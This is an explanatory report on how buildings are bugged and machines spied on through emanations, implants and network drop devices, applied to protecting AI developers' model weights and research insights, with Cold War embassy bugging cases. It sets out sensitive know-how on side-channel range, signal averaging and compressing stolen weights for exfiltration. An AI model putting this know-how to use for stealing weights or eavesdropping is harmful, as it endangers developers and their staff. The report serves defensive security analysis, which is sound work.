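# Bugs, emanations and planted devices: technical surveillance of buildings and what it means for AI developers

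## How rooms and machines are spied on, and what an AI developer has to protect

Technical surveillance means collecting information from a place with devices or sensors rather than through people's reports. The best-known tool is the bug, a hidden device that captures speech in a room. Other tools target machines. An implant is hardware secretly added to a computer, cable or network to copy or pass on data. A drop device is a small computer that an intruder plants on a building's network to give an outsider remote access. Intelligence services call this kind of work close-access operations because, unlike ordinary hacking over the internet, it needs someone or something physically in or near the target.

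Some methods work without installing anything in the target. A working machine gives off radio noise, sound, light and small changes in its power draw. Engineers call these compromising emanations when they reveal what the machine is processing. The US government has long studied and controlled them under the cover name TEMPEST. Computer scientists use a wider term, side channel, for any physical by-product of computation from which an observer can infer data. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, dates US awareness of compromising emanations to the Second World War, although the first unclassified paper on them appeared only in 1985.

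### The four steps

Every surveillance operation has to complete four steps. A person or device must get into the building, or near enough to it. A sensor must pick up a signal that carries the information. That signal, or a recording of it, must reach the people who want it. Those people must then make sense of it, which can mean transcribing hours of talk or picking a faint pattern out of noise. A defender who reliably blocks any one step stops the operation, and the hardest step varies greatly between methods.

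The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes an alleged room bug at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. An engineer there is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept speech, and is presumed innocent. The details here come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarizes the government's press release. Company personnel found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room about two days after it was installed. If the allegation is true, the engineer didn't have to break in, because they already worked for the company, though they didn't have permission to enter that room. Picking up speech was easy too, because people in a meeting talk loudly enough for the whole room to hear. The weak step was getting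 the audio out, because a recorder keeps it until somebody comes back for it. Prosecutors allege that the engineer returned on October 5, five days after the discovery, and appeared to look behind the television. The contents were encrypted, but a listener with the right key could have understood them.

A spy who uses a compromising emanation does not have to enter the room or go back for a device, because the signal leaves the room by itself. RAND cites an experiment in which researchers outside the room extracted a computer's decryption keys from its electrical emanations, using equipment that cost $3,000. The hard part is sensing and interpreting the signal. It is faint, other electronics easily drown it out, and the raw measurement is meaningless until someone who understands the cipher software works back from it to the key.

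One kind of implant is a USB cable with a chip hidden inside. RAND found such cables on sale for as little as $180, and each gives its owner remote control of the device at the other end. The hard step is getting the cable to the right desk. A thief can rely on a careless employee or send someone with a reason to be in the building. At Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, attackers posing as overnight janitors put keyloggers, which record what a person types, on the bank's computers. Once the cable is in place, the rest is fairly easy, because the chip is already on the data's path, has its own means of communication, and delivers readable text or direct control of the machine, with little left to decode.

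A drop device spies through the network. A visitor might plug a computer the size of a pack of cards into a spare network socket in a meeting room. It collects whatever the network lets it reach and can report back over the company's own internet connection or a mobile-phone link. The files it finds are ordinary files, but the outsider still has to search an unfamiliar network for the ones that matter. That takes time, and security teams monitor for this sort of unexplained searching.

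### Weights, insights and keys

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are the most obvious thing to steal from an AI developer. They are the product of everything the developer spent on computing, data and research. RAND quoted reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models of their day. A thief who has the weights avoids that spending and, to run the model, needs only enough computing power to answer queries and knowledge of the model's architecture, some of which the thief might infer from the weights.

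Weights are also too large to memorize or pass on in conversation. In 2024 RAND put the size of a frontier model at terabytes and expected it to grow. Most engineers and all customers only need to send a model questions and receive answers, so a developer can keep the full file on a small number of access-controlled servers and off every laptop. RAND's benchmark includes this measure from the second of its five security levels upward.

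AI developers also have to protect their algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its report on weights, defines these as the novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight may be a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code, or a tuning trick that fits into a few sentences. It may concern how developers design and train a model, refine it after training, or run it cheaply. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

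A stolen insight gives the thief a better way of building models, though not a working model, and the advantage carries over to later models. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. An adversary who had learned the core techniques before their publication could have improved every language model it went on to train. To use a stolen insight, the thief needs chips, data and engineers, or a buyer who has them. Some insights are valuable for only a few weeks, until a competitor finds the same thing, and others for years.

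A company can't also lock its insights in a few servers, because people have to know them to use them. A researcher who finds a better training method explains it to colleagues, an engineer turns it into code, somebody draws it on a whiteboard, and somebody else puts it on a slide for management. Each step makes another copy. Experts at the RAND workshop behind the 2026 report pointed out that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*.

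Bugs are a more serious threat to insights than to weights. Speech carries so little data that a bug will never capture a set of weights, but it may capture an insight in one sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of getting at insights, 38 of them taken from the earlier work on weights. Three of the six they added involve watching or listening: surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, and reading over someone's shoulder. The experts they consulted still ranked human sources, including employees who talk too freely, as the highest-priority threat.

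Keys and passwords guard both assets, so a method that captures only a little data can help a spy steal much more. RAND notes that many specialists consider it infeasible to leak full weights through a side channel, because the channel is too slow and the weights are too big. A decryption key, though, is tiny. A spy can read the key from a machine's emanations, or get the password from a keylogger, but still needs a faster route to take the weights.

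### The research office and the compute site

These assets are kept in two rather different kinds of building. One is the research office, where a bug could pick up a lot of conversation. People there also write on whiteboards and leave code on their screens, and cleaners, contractors, job candidates and guests all come into the building. Staff take laptops home, to hotels and to conferences, where the developer doesn't control the room.

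A compute site is a data center where AI models are trained or run. Few people work there and little of what they say is worth recording, so a microphone between the racks would mostly pick up fan noise. The site's machines hold the model weights, the code in use and the keys that protect them. These machines arrive in large shipments, and an attacker could get in by tampering with a delivery. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recount reporting from 2015 that the US National Security Agency had intercepted network equipment on its way to Syria's state telecommunications company, put malware on it and sent it on.

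The office and the server site are not fully separate, because people in the office operate the site's machines. An administrator's laptop may hold the password to servers in another state, so a keylogger on it could expose the weights as well as whatever the administrator types about research.

### Who the attackers are

Whether these threats are realistic depends on the attacker. RAND sorts operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The figures for each class are rough upper limits.

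| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for an easy target |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal group, industrial spies, disgruntled employee |
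| OC4 | About 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Ordinary operation of a leading state's services |
| OC5 | About 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operation of the most capable states |

RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about the same. An employee has far less money and skill than a syndicate but starts inside the building. Someone who hides a recorder in their employer's meeting room on their own initiative belongs in OC3. According to RAND, the most capable states can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that matter most to them.

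Equipment prices are a poor guide to which class of attacker a defender should fear. An OC1 amateur can afford the $180 cable, and an OC2 attacker can afford the $3,000 set-up for reading keys through a wall. Such attackers mostly lack access to the right room and, for emanations, the skill to interpret the signal. States have both, along with tools they have already paid for, so one more operation costs them much less than developing the method did. In its 2024 assessment, RAND judged eight of the 38 routes to the weights likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 and feasible for OC4 or OC5.

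### What the evidence is like

Public knowledge of technical surveillance comes from several kinds of source, and each has its own bias. Physical theory gives limits on how far sound and radio signals carry, but it assumes idealized rooms and equipment and can't show whether anyone has tried to intercept them. Case reports show that someone has, but they are a selected sample, because the public hears of operations that failed or that an agency revealed decades later. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so counting known cases will understate what capable states do.

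Laboratory experiments tend to overstate how well an attack would work in practice, because the researchers choose the target machine, the distance and often the background noise, and they publish the set-up that worked. Field measurements in ordinary buildings avoid much of this bias, but they cover few places, and an odd signal in a real city may have an innocent explanation. Protective standards record what a government thinks a building needs. The threat information behind them is often secret, so an outsider can't easily tell a necessary requirement from one kept out of habit.

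The main evidence on AI developers in particular is expert judgment, which extrapolates from all the other evidence. In RAND's 2024 interviews, experts' opinions varied little on conventional hacking, but side-channel attacks were among the topics they disagreed about most. They also disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. Only one of the 20 participants in the 2026 panel had listed expertise in radio-frequency attacks. Some panelists with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding were worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential against states. This second group may know of operations that the first has never heard of, but its members have also spent their careers in buildings where such measures are normal.

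## Theory of range, noise, shielding and bandwidth

A signal that leaks from a building weakens on its way out through the walls, and a spy outside has to pick what remains out of background noise. The weakening and the noise together limit how many bits per second the leak can carry. This limit matters a great deal to an AI developer because a file of model weights is tens of billions of times larger than the key that protects it.

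### Decibels and distance

Engineers compare signal strengths in decibels (dB). The difference between two powers P1 and P2 is 10 log10(P1/P2) dB, so 10 dB means a tenfold difference in power, 20 dB a hundredfold, 60 dB a millionfold, and 3 dB very nearly a doubling. Because the scale is logarithmic, successive losses add. If a wall lets through a fifth of the power (a loss of 7 dB) and distance cuts the rest to a hundredth (20 dB), the total loss is 27 dB.

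In open space a radio signal spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance, so the power that reaches an antenna falls with the square of the distance. An antenna ten times farther away receives a hundredth of the power, which is 20 dB less. Sound in open air follows the same rule. Extending the guarded ground around a source from 1 meter to 10 therefore weakens the signal a spy can receive by the same factor as extending it from 10 meters to 100.

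Signal strength falls more steeply very close to the source. The currents and charges in a circuit create fields around it that store energy and return it to the circuit in every cycle, instead of carrying it away. These fields can weaken by 60 dB for each tenfold increase in distance. They dominate within about a sixth of a wavelength, which is 14 centimeters for a signal at 350 megahertz and 48 meters for one at 1 megahertz. A probe held against a computer's casing can therefore pick up signals that an antenna across the room never will.

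Indoors the rule is only a rough guide. Markus Kuhn's *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* (2005) collects published models of indoor signal loss. One gives a loss of about 33 dB for each tenfold increase in distance across an ordinary office floor at 900 megahertz, while a corridor can guide the wave and reduce the loss to about 18 dB. A double plasterboard wall weakens the signal by 3.8 dB and a concrete block wall by 7 dB. Field strength can also vary by as much as 20 dB within a meter, so a spy who receives nothing in one spot may only need to move the antenna. A later measurement is consistent with these figures. In *RAMBO* (2024), an experiment that used a computer's memory chips as a radio transmitter, the signal lost 30 dB between half a meter and 7 meters, compared with the 23 dB it would have lost in open space.

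### Noise and shielding

Whether an eavesdropper can recover a signal depends mainly on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the signal's strength relative to everything else the antenna picks up. According to Kuhn, a person can read text from a screen's emissions once the signal is about 10 dB above the noise. Business districts are roughly 10 dB noisier than quiet countryside, so 10 meters of distance protects an office in town as well as 30 meters protects a remote site.

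Kuhn worked through an example in which a spy sits 30 meters away with a group of antennas small enough to hide in a vehicle. The antennas add 16 dB and signal processing adds 15 dB, but distance takes away 30 dB compared with a measurement at 1 meter, the walls take away 5 dB, and the receiver's own noise takes away 10 dB. The net loss is 14 dB. Equipment whose emissions at 1 meter are less than 14 dB above the outdoor noise is therefore too weak for this spy to detect above the noise. To recover readable text, the spy needs emissions at least 24 dB above the outdoor noise.

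Ordinary office equipment doesn't have to meet anything like this standard. Civilian rules exist to stop computers from disturbing radio and television, and they allow emissions about 61 dB above the limit Kuhn proposed. Since a signal 60 dB stronger can be received from a thousand times as far away, Kuhn concluded that under ideal conditions a spy could receive the strongest legal emissions from kilometers away. This is a worst case, because the displays Kuhn managed to read emitted between 10 and 240 nanowatts at peak, thousands of times less than the half a milliwatt that the rules permit.

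Shielding is subtracted from the signal budget. Kuhn estimates that a metal-lined room that weakens radio signals by 60 dB is enough against a spy 30 meters away, provided the equipment inside meets the civilian rules. If the spy can put an antenna 30 centimeters from the shield, the distance is 100 times smaller and the signal is 40 dB stronger. The room then needs 100 dB of shielding, the figure in the US National Security Agency's specification for shielded enclosures. A developer can therefore use less shielding if it controls more of the surrounding space, which is hard to do when it shares a wall with another tenant.

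### Averaging

A spy can also improve the signal-to-noise ratio by adding up repetitions of a signal. A computer screen redraws its picture about 60 times a second, and as long as the picture stays the same, the video electronics emit the same signal each time. The spy records many repetitions, lines them up and adds them together. N copies of the signal add up to N times the voltage and N² times the power. The noise differs each time and partly cancels, so its power grows only N-fold. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by a factor of N, or 10 log10 N dB. One second of a still screen supplies 60 copies and a gain of about 18 dB, the same as moving the antenna nearly eight times closer.

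To line up and add the copies from one second of signal, the spy must know the redraw rate to within about six parts in a billion, by Kuhn's formula for a monitor with 1.4 million pixel positions per frame. The clocks in graphics cards drift by more than that within seconds, so tuning by hand fails. But a computer can find the exact rate afterwards by searching the recording for repetitions. The remaining limit is how long the user leaves the screen unchanged, which may be a few seconds or many minutes.

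Most of a computer's other emissions are harder for a spy to use. In *Soft Tempest*, their 1998 study of how software can control a computer's radio emissions, Kuhn and Anderson noted that signals from the processor and peripherals are usually transient. They found a few exceptions, such as the circuit that constantly checks which key someone is pressing. A spy can also exploit encryption, because a machine may use the same encryption key thousands of times, and each use is another chance to measure it.

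A listener can't reduce noise by averaging repetitions of a spoken sentence, because even if the speaker says it again, the second sound wave won't match the first closely enough to add. The listener can combine signals from several microphones, but has to place them before the conversation starts.

### Shannon's limit

The American mathematician Claude Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, proved how much information a noisy channel can carry:

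C = B log2(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity, the highest rate in bits per second at which anyone can send data with as few errors as they like. B is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the frequency band in use. S is the average power of the signal at the receiver, and N is the average power of the noise in that band. S/N is a plain ratio, not a value in decibels, so 10 dB becomes 10 and 20 dB becomes 100.

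A channel 1 megahertz wide with a signal 10 dB above the noise has a capacity of 1,000,000 × log2(11), or about 3.5 million bits per second. If the spy moves ten times farther away in open space, the signal drops to a tenth of the noise and the capacity to about 138,000 bits per second. Another tenfold step leaves the signal a thousand times weaker than the noise, but the capacity is still about 1,400 bits per second. A signal far weaker than the noise can therefore still leak information. For signals this weak, capacity falls in proportion to power, and each further tenfold step in distance cuts it about a hundredfold.

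Real leaks carry much less than this, because Shannon assumed a sender who encodes the message in the best possible way, over long stretches of signal. A machine that leaks by accident does no such encoding. A spy can infect it with software that transmits on purpose, but even then the rate may be low. Kuhn and Anderson made a monitor radiate tones that a cheap radio could pick up, and estimated the typical data rate of such a channel at around 50 bits per second. They pointed out that at this rate the software has to choose what to send, and suggested password files, keys and documents found by searching the disk. Sending faster also shortens the range. In *RAMBO*, a signal that held each bit for 10 milliseconds reached 7 meters, while one that held each bit for 1 millisecond reached only 3.

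The formula also assumes white noise, which is spread evenly over the band and has no pattern. Shannon showed that white noise limits communication more than any other noise of the same power. A developer who relies on a city's radio clutter to mask signals therefore gets less protection than the clutter's strength suggests, because a spy can filter out a broadcasting station or tune to a quiet part of the spectrum.

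### Weights, speech and keys

How much these rates matter depends on the size of the secret. A model of one trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits, which is at the low end of RAND's 2024 estimate for leading models. An encryption key may be only 256 bits.

Speech falls in between. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 people reading short texts aloud in 17 languages. They multiplied each reader's speed in syllables per second by the average information in a syllable, which is higher when the syllable is harder to predict from the one before. Some languages are much faster than others, but the fast ones carry less information per syllable. The average rate was about 39 bits per second, or roughly 140,000 bits per hour of talk.

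The table adds a body of code, because some algorithmic insights are long. It assumes 50,000 lines of 40 characters.

| Secret | Size in bits | At 100 bits per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 | Under 3 seconds | Under a millisecond | Under a microsecond |
| One hour of talk | 140,000 | 23 minutes | 0.14 seconds | Under a millisecond |
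| 50,000 lines of code | 16 million | 44 hours | 16 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| One trillion weights | 8 trillion | About 2,500 years | 93 days | 2.2 hours |

Slow channels therefore threaten keys, conversations and even whole code bases, but a thief who wants the full weights needs something close to an ordinary network connection or a stolen drive. For the same reason, limiting how fast data can leave the servers protects weights much better than it protects anything else.

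The speech figure probably overstates how much information an hour in a conference room carries, because Coupé and colleagues left pauses longer than 150 milliseconds out of their timing, and real meetings are full of pauses. Stored speech takes up more space than the figure suggests, though. A plain text transcript at 150 words a minute takes about 430,000 bits an hour, and an ordinary MP3 recording at 128 kilobits per second takes 460 million. A bug that sends live sound at that quality needs a channel more than a thousand times faster than the slowest one in the table, but the slowest is almost fast enough for a bug that turns speech into text first.

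### Compression, partial theft and interpretation

The table treats the weights as a fixed number of bits, but a thief can compress them. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) observe that normal compression has to leave a model fast to run, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with extra training. They compressed a model of 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, which they count as 16-fold compression. After retraining, it scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 56.5 percent for the original.

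At 1.15 bits per weight, the trillion-weight model takes 13 days to send at 1 megabit per second instead of 93. At 100 bits per second it still takes about 360 years. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models shrink further, perhaps to a tenth of a bit per weight, because a 70-billion-weight model still matched its original closely at that size. They compared only the numbers and did not test whether the shrunken model worked. Even at a tenth of a bit per weight, sending the trillion-weight model at 100 bits per second would take about 32 years. Their compression also worked less well on a 7-billion-weight model with much less retraining, whose score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at 1.5 bits per weight.

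Compression matters most for channels of middling speed, because a shorter theft gives the defender less time to notice it. In a simple model by Brown and colleagues, a theft that takes T days, with a probability p of discovery each day, succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. With a 1 percent daily chance of discovery, a 93-day theft succeeds 39 percent of the time and a 13-day theft about 87 percent. The model ignores the possibility that the thief's own activity raises the odds of discovery, and compressing a huge file on the defender's servers is conspicuous.

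Theft can also be partial. Brown and colleagues assume that an incomplete set of weights is worth far less than a complete one, which seems right for anyone who wants to run the model. An incomplete key can still be useful, because a spy who has recovered 200 of its 256 bits can try the 2^56 remaining combinations, which is within reach of modern computers. Insights lose even less value when only part is stolen, since one sentence from an hour's talk may be the only one worth having.

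Shannon's formula also leaves out the work of interpreting what the spy receives. By his sampling theorem, recording a band of frequencies takes two measurements per second for every hertz of bandwidth. Kuhn considers 50 megahertz typical for reading a screen, which means 100 million measurements a second, or more than 8 terabytes a day at one byte each. A spy could collect more data than the whole model contains and still have to find a few hundred useful bits in it.

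## Case reports of microphones hidden in diplomatic buildings

States have put great effort into hiding microphones in each other's embassies and ministries. In the best-known cases, the device was inside something the occupants had accepted, such as a gift, a new wall or a whole building.

### The Great Seal bug

By the usual account, the Young Pioneers, a Soviet youth organization, gave the US ambassador in Moscow, Averell Harriman, a carved wooden copy of the Great Seal of the United States on August 4, 1945. Harriman hung it in the library of Spaso House, the ambassador's residence. In 1952 an American technician found a microphone inside it, which US agencies nicknamed the Thing. Reuvers and Simons (2015) note in *The Great Seal Bug* that other writers date the gift to July 1945 or to the Yalta conference that February.

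The device had no battery and no wires. The FBI (1952), whose laboratory took it apart, described a silver-plated copper cylinder about an inch across and three-quarters of an inch long, with a nine-inch antenna sticking out of its side. It weighed 1.1 ounces. Very thin metal foil closed one end, and a post inside held a flat disk just behind the foil.

A hollow metal cylinder resonates at particular radio frequencies, much as a bottle sounds a note when someone blows across its neck. This one resonated at about 1,700 megahertz, and Soviet operators outside the house aimed a radio beam of that frequency at the library. The antenna fed a little of the beam into the cylinder, which sent part of the energy back out through the same antenna. When someone spoke, the sound moved the foil toward the disk and away again, which changed the capacitance between them and shifted the cylinder slightly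 in and out of tune with the beam. The returned signal therefore grew stronger and weaker in step with the sound, and a receiver outside turned those changes back into speech, as an AM radio does.

The beam weakens on its way in, and the returning signal weakens on its way out. In open space, each tenfold increase in distance therefore weakens the signal from this kind of bug by 40 dB, compared with 20 dB for one that has its own transmitter. The FBI cited calculations by the US Naval Research Laboratory that, with nothing in the way, a 1-watt transmitter could operate the device from 180 meters, and a 900-watt transmitter with powerful antennas from 24 kilometers. In a test near buildings, with about 2 watts and a less sensitive receiver, the range was only about 30 meters. The wood of the seal also shortened the range greatly.

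The listeners were therefore probably close by. According to NSA's *Cold War* (2021), a museum text from the US signals-intelligence agency, they used a van parked outside. Reuvers and Simons think a neighboring building more likely, because a van returning for years would have attracted attention.

The Great Seal bug lacked the features that ordinary searches looked for. According to *Great Seal Bug Part 4*, it needed no current or wires and contained no iron for a metal detector to find. Sound reached its foil through pinholes in the wood under the eagle's bill, and the FBI thought a searcher would normally miss them. The bug also gave off no signal unless a radio beam was aimed at it, and Reuvers and Simons believe the Soviet operators switched the beam off when they learned of a search.

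The method's weakness was that anyone nearby with a suitable receiver could also hear the room. In 1951 a British radio operator monitoring Soviet air force traffic heard the British air attaché's voice. An engineer flew out and searched the British embassy but found no bug. Later an American overheard talk that seemed to come from Spaso House, and State Department inspectors found nothing there either.

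In September 1952 the State Department sent one of those inspectors, Joseph Bezjian, to try again under cover. Bezjian sent the search equipment ahead and stayed at Spaso House for three days as a guest. Ambassador George Kennan then dictated an unclassified text to give the listeners something to record. Meanwhile Bezjian searched the house with a receiver that picks up strong radio signals without being tuned to one frequency, and traced a signal to the library wall where the seal hung. In Kennan's memoir, quoted in *The Great Seal Bug Part 3*, the technician hacked at the bricks behind the seal with a mason's hammer before attacking the carving itself.

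Many accounts say the bug worked for seven years, but the FBI's examination casts doubt on that. The seal contained a second hollow, far larger than the device needed, and the FBI thought it had probably held an earlier microphone. The large hollow looked like the work of a professional woodworker, while the groove for the Thing's antenna was crude and unfinished. The FBI estimated that someone could have fitted the device in under two hours, not counting the time to take the seal apart and hide the marks. The wood gave no clue to when the device was fitted. Soviet workers had ample opportunity when they redecorated Spaso House without American supervision before Kennan moved in. Seven years is therefore best read as the longest time this device could have worked.

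The United States kept the find secret at first. The Washington Evening Star printed part of the story in March 1953, but few other papers picked it up. On May 26, 1960, after the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane, US ambassador to the United Nations Henry Cabot Lodge showed the seal and its bug to the Security Council. According to the US State Department's *Spies, Leaks, Bugs, and Diplomats*, Lodge said the US had found more than 100 hidden listening devices in its embassies and residences in Soviet bloc countries. The Council rejected the Soviet resolution against the United States by seven votes to two.

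By then American and British engineers had copied the idea. The CIA began its own program of battery-free bugs in 1954 and in 1958 used the technology to listen to the Soviet embassy in The Hague for more than six months. Reuvers and Simons report that the agency had lost interest by 1965, mainly because such bugs need a strong beam. A defender who detects an unexplained microwave signal aimed at a building can hold sensitive meetings elsewhere without finding the bug.

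### The new US embassy in Moscow

In 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange sites for new embassies, and in December 1972 they settled how to build them. According to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*, the host country would supply the materials for the foundations and frame and do the structural work. The country that owned the embassy would choose all other materials, and its own workers would finish the inside of the top four floors. Construction of the American office building began in 1979.

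Soviet factories cast the concrete parts for the new US embassy in Moscow away from the site. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) found that no American had supervised the casting. At the Moscow site, 20 to 30 US Navy construction sailors watched 600 to 800 Soviet laborers. At the new Soviet embassy site in Washington, about 30 Soviet supervisors watched 100 Americans, inspected all materials and accepted only concrete poured on site. The American blueprints labeled almost every office by name, so the builders in Moscow could see which rooms were sensitive. US intelligence agencies had expected to find any bugs and neutralize them afterwards.

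In 1980, Victor Sheymov, a defector from the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, urged the US to stop work on its new embassy in Moscow, according to a statement to Congress by Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee (Hyde 1990, *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'*). Sheymov said the KGB planned to put devices in the concrete and steel beams, tunnel to the foundations so that it could add more later, and plant others in furniture and equipment. US agencies got their first independent confirmation in 1982, but the State Department didn't lock out the Soviet workers until August 1985, when the building was about 65 percent complete.

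American technicians then searched the empty building around the clock, working in silence in case some of the devices were live. The Senate committee called the result the "most massive, sophisticated, and skillfully executed bugging operation in history" but kept the technical details secret.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) supplies some of these details from later histories. Searchers found bugs where steel beams met, reinforcing bars altered to work as transmitters, and a hidden power source shaped like a bow tie. Soviet workers had also thrown loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse scanners and metal detectors. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary who investigated for the State Department, testified in June 1987 that the US still did not understand the technology or the strategy behind it.

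Removing the devices proved impractical for two reasons. Many were inside load-bearing parts of the building, and Hyde (1990) explained in *Embassy Moscow* that engineers feared further cutting would weaken the structure. The searchers also could not know when they had finished. According to Sheymov, the KGB habitually planted several independent systems, so finding one revealed little about the others. Hyde added that the KGB could benefit from letting the Americans find a few devices, because they might then believe they had found them all.

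In 1987 the Senate committee recommended demolishing the building, on which the government had spent $23 million of a $65 million budget. *Overseas Construction* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, gives the State Department's original estimate for the whole embassy complex as $75 million to $100 million. By March 1987 Congress had appropriated $192 million for the complex. The Reagan administration endorsed demolition in October 1988, and the next administration studied the question again and reached the same conclusion in December 1989.

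GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990) sets out the choices. The State Department wanted $270 million to demolish everything above the basement and rebuild on the same foundation, with most of the money going to security. It had also considered three alternatives, at estimated costs of $222 million to $336 million:

- tear the building down to the fourth floor and rebuild the top;
- put up a new office building elsewhere and turn the old one into apartments;
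- finish the old one for unclassified work and build a secure annex on another site.

The department thought that these left security gaps, cost too much or would take too long.

Congress could not agree on any of them. According to Hyde, the Senate Appropriations Committee wanted to start demolition, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 16 to 0 against the administration's plan, and the House Appropriations Committee objected to the price. Congress refused the $270 million for fiscal year 1991.

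The end of the Soviet Union broke the deadlock. In December 1991 the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, gave the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, a file of plans for the bugging and a case of the devices used. Strauss replied that if the Americans moved in, people would believe the KGB had handed over only three-quarters of the bugs.

In June 1992 Russia agreed to let Americans complete the building with American materials and to an American design. Congress appropriated $240 million over two years and approved a plan in October 1994. Starting in January 1997, contractors with top-secret clearances demolished the building down to the sixth-floor slab, then added four floors and a penthouse for sensitive work. The lower Soviet-built floors remained for public functions and other low-security business. The State Department allowed staff to move in from May 5, 2000, after officials certified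 that the building complied with a construction security law. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a total cost above $370 million.

Few AI developers will face such conditions. The KGB controlled the factory, the workforce and the buildings around the site, while a foreign service that targeted an office in San Francisco would have to get its people hired by a contractor. But a company could easily repeat some of the American mistakes, such as handing every bidder a floor plan that marks the research rooms.

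Hyde said that even if nobody discussed secrets on the unclassified floors, the KGB could learn there who was unhappy, who was quarreling with whom and what people's schedules were, and use this to choose whom to recruit as a spy. A bug in an AI company's kitchen could help a spy in the same way, even if it never picked up a training method.

### Dili and Addis Ababa

In 2004 Australia and newly independent East Timor were negotiating a treaty on oil and gas under the sea between them. Bernard Collaery, a lawyer who later represented East Timor, told Australian radio that the head of the Australian Secret Intelligence Service (ASIS) had sent technicians to Dili, the capital, and that they put listening devices into the walls of the cabinet offices, which an Australian aid program was renovating (transcript in APSN, 2014). According to The Independent's *Lawyer acting for East Timor is raided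 by Australian agents*, the team allegedly recorded ministers before and after each negotiating session and sent transcripts home by diplomatic bag.

The case came to light through a member of the ASIS team, whom the courts call Witness K. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Story of the Shameful Timor Prosecution*, Witness K complained to the official who oversees the intelligence services because Alexander Downer, foreign minister during the talks, had taken a well-paid consultancy with Woodside Petroleum, the company developing the gas.

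East Timor began arbitration against Australia in April 2013. According to the Law Council of Australia's *Witness K/Collaery prosecution* (2018), the Australian government charged Witness K and Collaery in June 2018 over communicating intelligence information about the bugging. The bugging probably happened, because a government is unlikely to prosecute people for revealing an operation that never took place, but no device has appeared in public.

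The evidence on the African Union is weaker. China built and furnished the organization's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde, citing anonymous African Union sources, reported that computers in the building had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. According to Asia Times' account of the report, technicians noticed heavy network traffic between midnight and 2 a.m., when the building was empty, and called in outside experts. According to Reuters' *China denies report it hacked African Union headquarters*, Le Monde also said a later sweep found microphones in desks and walls.

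China's ambassador to the African Union called the report "preposterous and absurd" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2018). The head of the African Union Commission, Moussa Faki Mahamat, also rejected it, saying in Beijing that the organization had no secret dossiers and nothing to spy on (Africanews, *AU has no secret files, nothing for China to spy on*, 2018). His remark mostly concerns whether a spy would have found anything useful, and he made it beside China's foreign minister. Still, Le Monde's witnesses stayed anonymous, and nobody has shown the microphones or published the traffic records. The claim about data transfers is better supported than the one about microphones, because it at least explains why the organization replaced its servers.

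| Case | How the device got in | How long it worked | How it came to light | What it yielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Seal bug, 1945–1952 | Inside a gift; someone may have fitted the final device later | At most seven years, perhaps far less | Radio operators overheard voices, then an undercover search | Speech in the ambassador's library; content unpublished |
| New US embassy in Moscow, 1979–1985 | Soviet factories and workers built the structure | Unknown; work stopped before diplomats moved in | A defector's warning, then inspections | Probably little, though it delayed the building by some 15 years |
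| East Timor cabinet offices, 2004 | Alleged: during an aid-funded renovation | During the treaty talks; end date unknown | A complaint by one of the officers | Alleged: ministers' talk around each session |
| African Union headquarters, 2012–2017 | Alleged: with the building, furniture and computers | Alleged: five years of data transfers; microphones unknown | Alleged: odd night-time traffic, then a sweep | Alleged: copies of files; take from microphones unknown |

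### What the public cases leave out

None of these four cases began with a routine bug sweep. Sweeps were still useful, since State Department engineers found more than 95 percent of the listening devices that US agencies discovered between 1948 and 1961. Historians retell the clever or embarrassing cases, which makes exotic devices look more common than they were. Hyde mentioned a plainer example, microphones that American technicians had recently removed from the US consulate in Leningrad. They had apparently been there for decades and still worked well.

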